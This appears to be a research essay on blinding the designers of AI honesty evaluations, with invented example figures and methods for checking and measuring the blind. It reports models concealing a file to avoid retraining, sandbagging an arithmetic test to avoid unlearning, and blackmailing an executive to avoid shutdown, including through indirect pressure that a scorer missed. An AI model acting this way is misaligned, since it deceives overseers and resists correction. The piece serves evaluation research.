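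To avoid such a push, a designer has to know which behaviour to watch for. In one of their environments, the model finds a note in which an earlier instance of itself says to leave a file out of its report and warns that mentioning the file would lead to retraining. A model that omits the file may be protecting itself or following the suggestion. In the invoice office, a blinded designer might add an email in which the finance manager writes, "The auditors are nervous, so keep the closing report clean." The designer could mean it only as background detail, but it would give the agent a reason to hide the double payment.

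Gerson and Aditya also show that ambiguity can badly distort a result. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the model read in a file that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead to unlearning. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, though it could score nearly 100%. According to the prompt, the test was also meant to determine "whether you can be deployed". In its reasoning, R1 often combined the two statements and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

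When the researchers removed the sentence about deployment and rewrote the file, sandbagging fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for OpenAI's o3. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the original behaviour. But the rewritten file was also longer and made the threat less prominent, so the models may have paid less attention to it. Either way, someone had to know the behaviour and read the runs to find the fault.

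That person does not have to be the designer. The evaluators can study pilot runs and add a general rule to the brief based on what they learn, such as "no message may suggest what the closing report should contain". They then discard the pilot offices and have a new designer write fresh ones. The new designer learns something about the behaviour from the rule, but never sees which offices produced omissions.

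### How much to tell the designer

Evaluators do not have to choose between telling the designer everything and telling it nothing. They can disclose information in four steps, each of which includes the ones above it:

| The designer also knows | What this buys in the invoice office | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The domain: accounts in a small company | Ordinary office work that nobody has shaped around dishonesty | Most offices give the agent no mistake to hide |
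| The behaviour: whether the agent discloses its own mistakes | More offices with a mistake, and fewer accidental reasons to hide it | The designer guesses the usual detector, or makes the temptation too dramatic |
| The required events: a duplicate invoice, a document that reveals it, a way to report | A program can check each event, and the detector's author can work in parallel | The offices resemble one another, and the plot looks like a test |
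| The detectors: what they read and which signs they look for | Few runs lost because a detector cannot process them | The offices favour forms of concealment that the detectors catch |

A designer that knows only the domain is useful for measuring how often mistakes and discoveries arise in ordinary work, but wasteful for studying what the agent does after a discovery. Telling the designer which behaviour is being studied helps, but the designer may still create a mistake that the detector cannot identify, such as a wrong delivery date when the detector looks for duplicate invoice numbers.

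Specifying the required events prevents that problem and seems to be the best level of blinding for most evaluations of honesty. A small set of offices whose designers had less information can serve as a check. If the agent omits its mistakes in 30% of usable runs in the main set, but in only 5% of usable runs in offices whose designers knew only the behaviour, the required events may be encouraging omissions.

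A shared file format and the event check already provide most of what also disclosing the detectors would add. Sometimes a detector needs unusual information, such as when the agent opened each document. The evaluators can ask for it without explaining why, but requesting only that item hints at what the detector checks. It is safer to require the office to log the time of every action, including many that the detector ignores.

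### Did the blind hold?

Evaluators also need to test whether the designer learned anything they meant to withhold. Searching its prompt is not enough. Yang's search for banned terms missed text that the surrounding software had added.

Thomson gives another example in a post about Prism, a group of agents that studies how evaluations work. One agent forms a hypothesis and changes part of a test. Another compares the resulting runs without seeing the hypothesis, and is supposed to know the conditions only as A, B and C, in shuffled order. But in a message that Thomson publishes, each letter appears beside a folder path, and the paths end in "placebo", "treatment" and "control". The analysing agent also noticed that one condition's prompt was about 110 characters shorter. It could have identified the conditions from either clue, though nothing in its report suggests that it did.

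Clinical researchers often check a blind by asking participants which treatment they think they received. Evaluators can similarly question designers. Suppose the evaluators have two detectors, one for omissions from the closing report and another for suspicious changes to the ledger. They draw one at random for each designer and keep the choice secret. After freezing the designer's office, they describe both detectors and ask the designer which one they drew. Asking earlier would reveal both detectors while the designer could still change the office.

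Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain several ways to summarise such guesses. Bang's index is

$$BI = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{unsure}}}.$$

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if equal numbers guess correctly and wrongly, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. If 26 of 40 designers guess correctly and 14 guess wrongly, the index is $(26-14)/40 = 0.30$.

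*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, classifies an index of 0.2 or more as "unblinded". By that rule, the designers' blind failed. But Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe such thresholds as ad hoc and prefer confidence intervals. With 40 designers, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.6, so the result could reflect anything from lucky guessing to a serious leak. A margin of ±0.2 would require about 96 designers if their guesses were random.

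A high index also doesn't prove that anything leaked. In one acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analyse, nearly all patients guessed that they had received real acupuncture, whichever treatment they had been given. All 42 patients in the real acupuncture group guessed this, giving that group an index of 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. So did 19 of the 21 patients in the sham group, giving that group an index of −0.81.

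Models with a favourite detector could produce the same pattern. Suppose the 40 designers divide as follows:

| Detector actually drawn | Guess "closing report" | Guess "ledger" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing report | 19 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ledger | 13 | 7 | −0.30 |

*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes comparing how often the two groups make one particular guess. Among the same 26 correct and 14 wrong guesses, 95% of the closing-report group and 65% of the ledger group guess "closing report", a difference of 0.30. A shared habit of guessing "closing report" explains why both figures are above half, but not why they differ, so the difference suggests a leak.

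The habit alone would still be a problem, because 19 of the 20 designers in the closing-report group correctly expected the detector in use. A better barrier would fix a leak, but it wouldn't stop designers from guessing correctly. That would take a less predictable detector or a different designer.

A correct guess also doesn't show that the designer used the knowledge. To test that, the evaluators can give the finished offices to a model from another family, describe the two detectors, and ask which one was drawn for each office. If the model does no better than chance across many offices, any leaked information probably had little visible effect on the designs.

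### Did the blind help?

An experiment to measure the benefit needs two groups of designers and two detectors. Both groups write invoice offices from the same list of required events, but the unblinded group also reads the *familiar* detector. A different author writes the *unseen* detector, which no designer reads. The same agents work in all the offices, and both detectors then process every run. Reviewers decide whether the agent concealed its mistake, without knowing the detectors' results or which group wrote the office.

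The following detection rates, the shares of real concealments that each detector catches, are invented:

| Offices written by | Familiar detector | Unseen detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unblinded designers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Blinded designers | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The difference of 0.30 is not all due to the designers' knowledge, because the familiar detector may simply be better. The blinded offices provide an estimate of that advantage, 0.08. The inflation that comes from knowing the detector is therefore

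$$(0.90 - 0.60) - (0.70 - 0.62) = 0.30 - 0.08 = 0.22.$$

If the two differences were equal, showing designers the detector would have caused no measurable inflation, and blinding would have had no benefit of this kind. The detectors should also have similar false-alarm rates, because a detector that flags every run will also catch every concealment.

Human labels are needed because a detector can miss an entire form of misbehaviour. Thomson used Prism on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which a model may blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The test's built-in scorer flagged all 72 runs in which GPT-4.1 pressured the executive directly, but none of the 39 in which it did so only through another person, for example by telling a colleague to confront him.

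Changes to the prompt seemed to affect whether the model used direct or indirect pressure. The built-in scorer flagged 72% of runs with the original prompt, 57% when Prism removed a few sentences that encouraged independent action, and 55% when Prism replaced them with neutral sentences. But by the analysing agent's count, the model used the executive's secret as leverage in 85% to 90% of runs under all three prompts. Anyone relying on the scorer could therefore have reported a fall in blackmail that had not occurred. The shift from direct to indirect pressure was statistically weak in these 120 runs, though Prism found it again in later experiments with a stronger change to the prompt.

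People make labelling errors too. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model*, a study of software design reviews, uses a correction that would also work here. Suppose the human labellers mark a share $p$ of the runs as concealment. On scripted runs with known answers, they correctly mark a share $s$ of the concealments and wrongly mark a share $f$ of the honest reports. The corrected share of concealments is

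$$\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

If $p = 0.40$, $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, the corrected rate, $(p - f)/(s - f)$, is 0.41, close to the observed 0.40 because the errors nearly cancel. With $f = 0.20$, the corrected rate would be 0.29.

The experiment would be affordable. Assuming the four detection rates are independent, about 126 concealments from each group of designers would give an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 0.22. If agents conceal their mistake in 30% of runs, each group would need about 420 runs, spread over many offices.

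A brief search found no published experiment that crosses designers and detectors in this way, though one may exist. The claim that blinding a designer helps currently rests on argument and evidence from related problems. The closest studies vary what a judge or reviewer sees. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) gives some reviewers only a design document and others the document with a transcript. It measures how many planted defects each group finds, and uses invented "sham" defects to estimate how often the judges wrongly credit a finding. These controls would suit an experiment on designers, which the study doesn't include.

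*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares a judge with and without access to the material that an output had to respect. It also returns the judge's report to the system that wrote the output and scores the revision. An experiment on designers could add a similar step, with a group that never sees the detector but receives its results and revises the office. If that group's offices showed the same inflation as those of the unblinded designers, hiding the detector's text would offer little protection once designers receive its results.

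The same experiment can measure the drawbacks of blinding. For each group, the evaluators would count how many drafts pass validation, how many hours of review they need, and in how many runs the agent discovers its mistake. A low yield is easier to fix than an inflated detection rate, because the evaluators can generate more blinded offices until they have enough usable runs, whereas more runs in offices written around the detector would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated rate.
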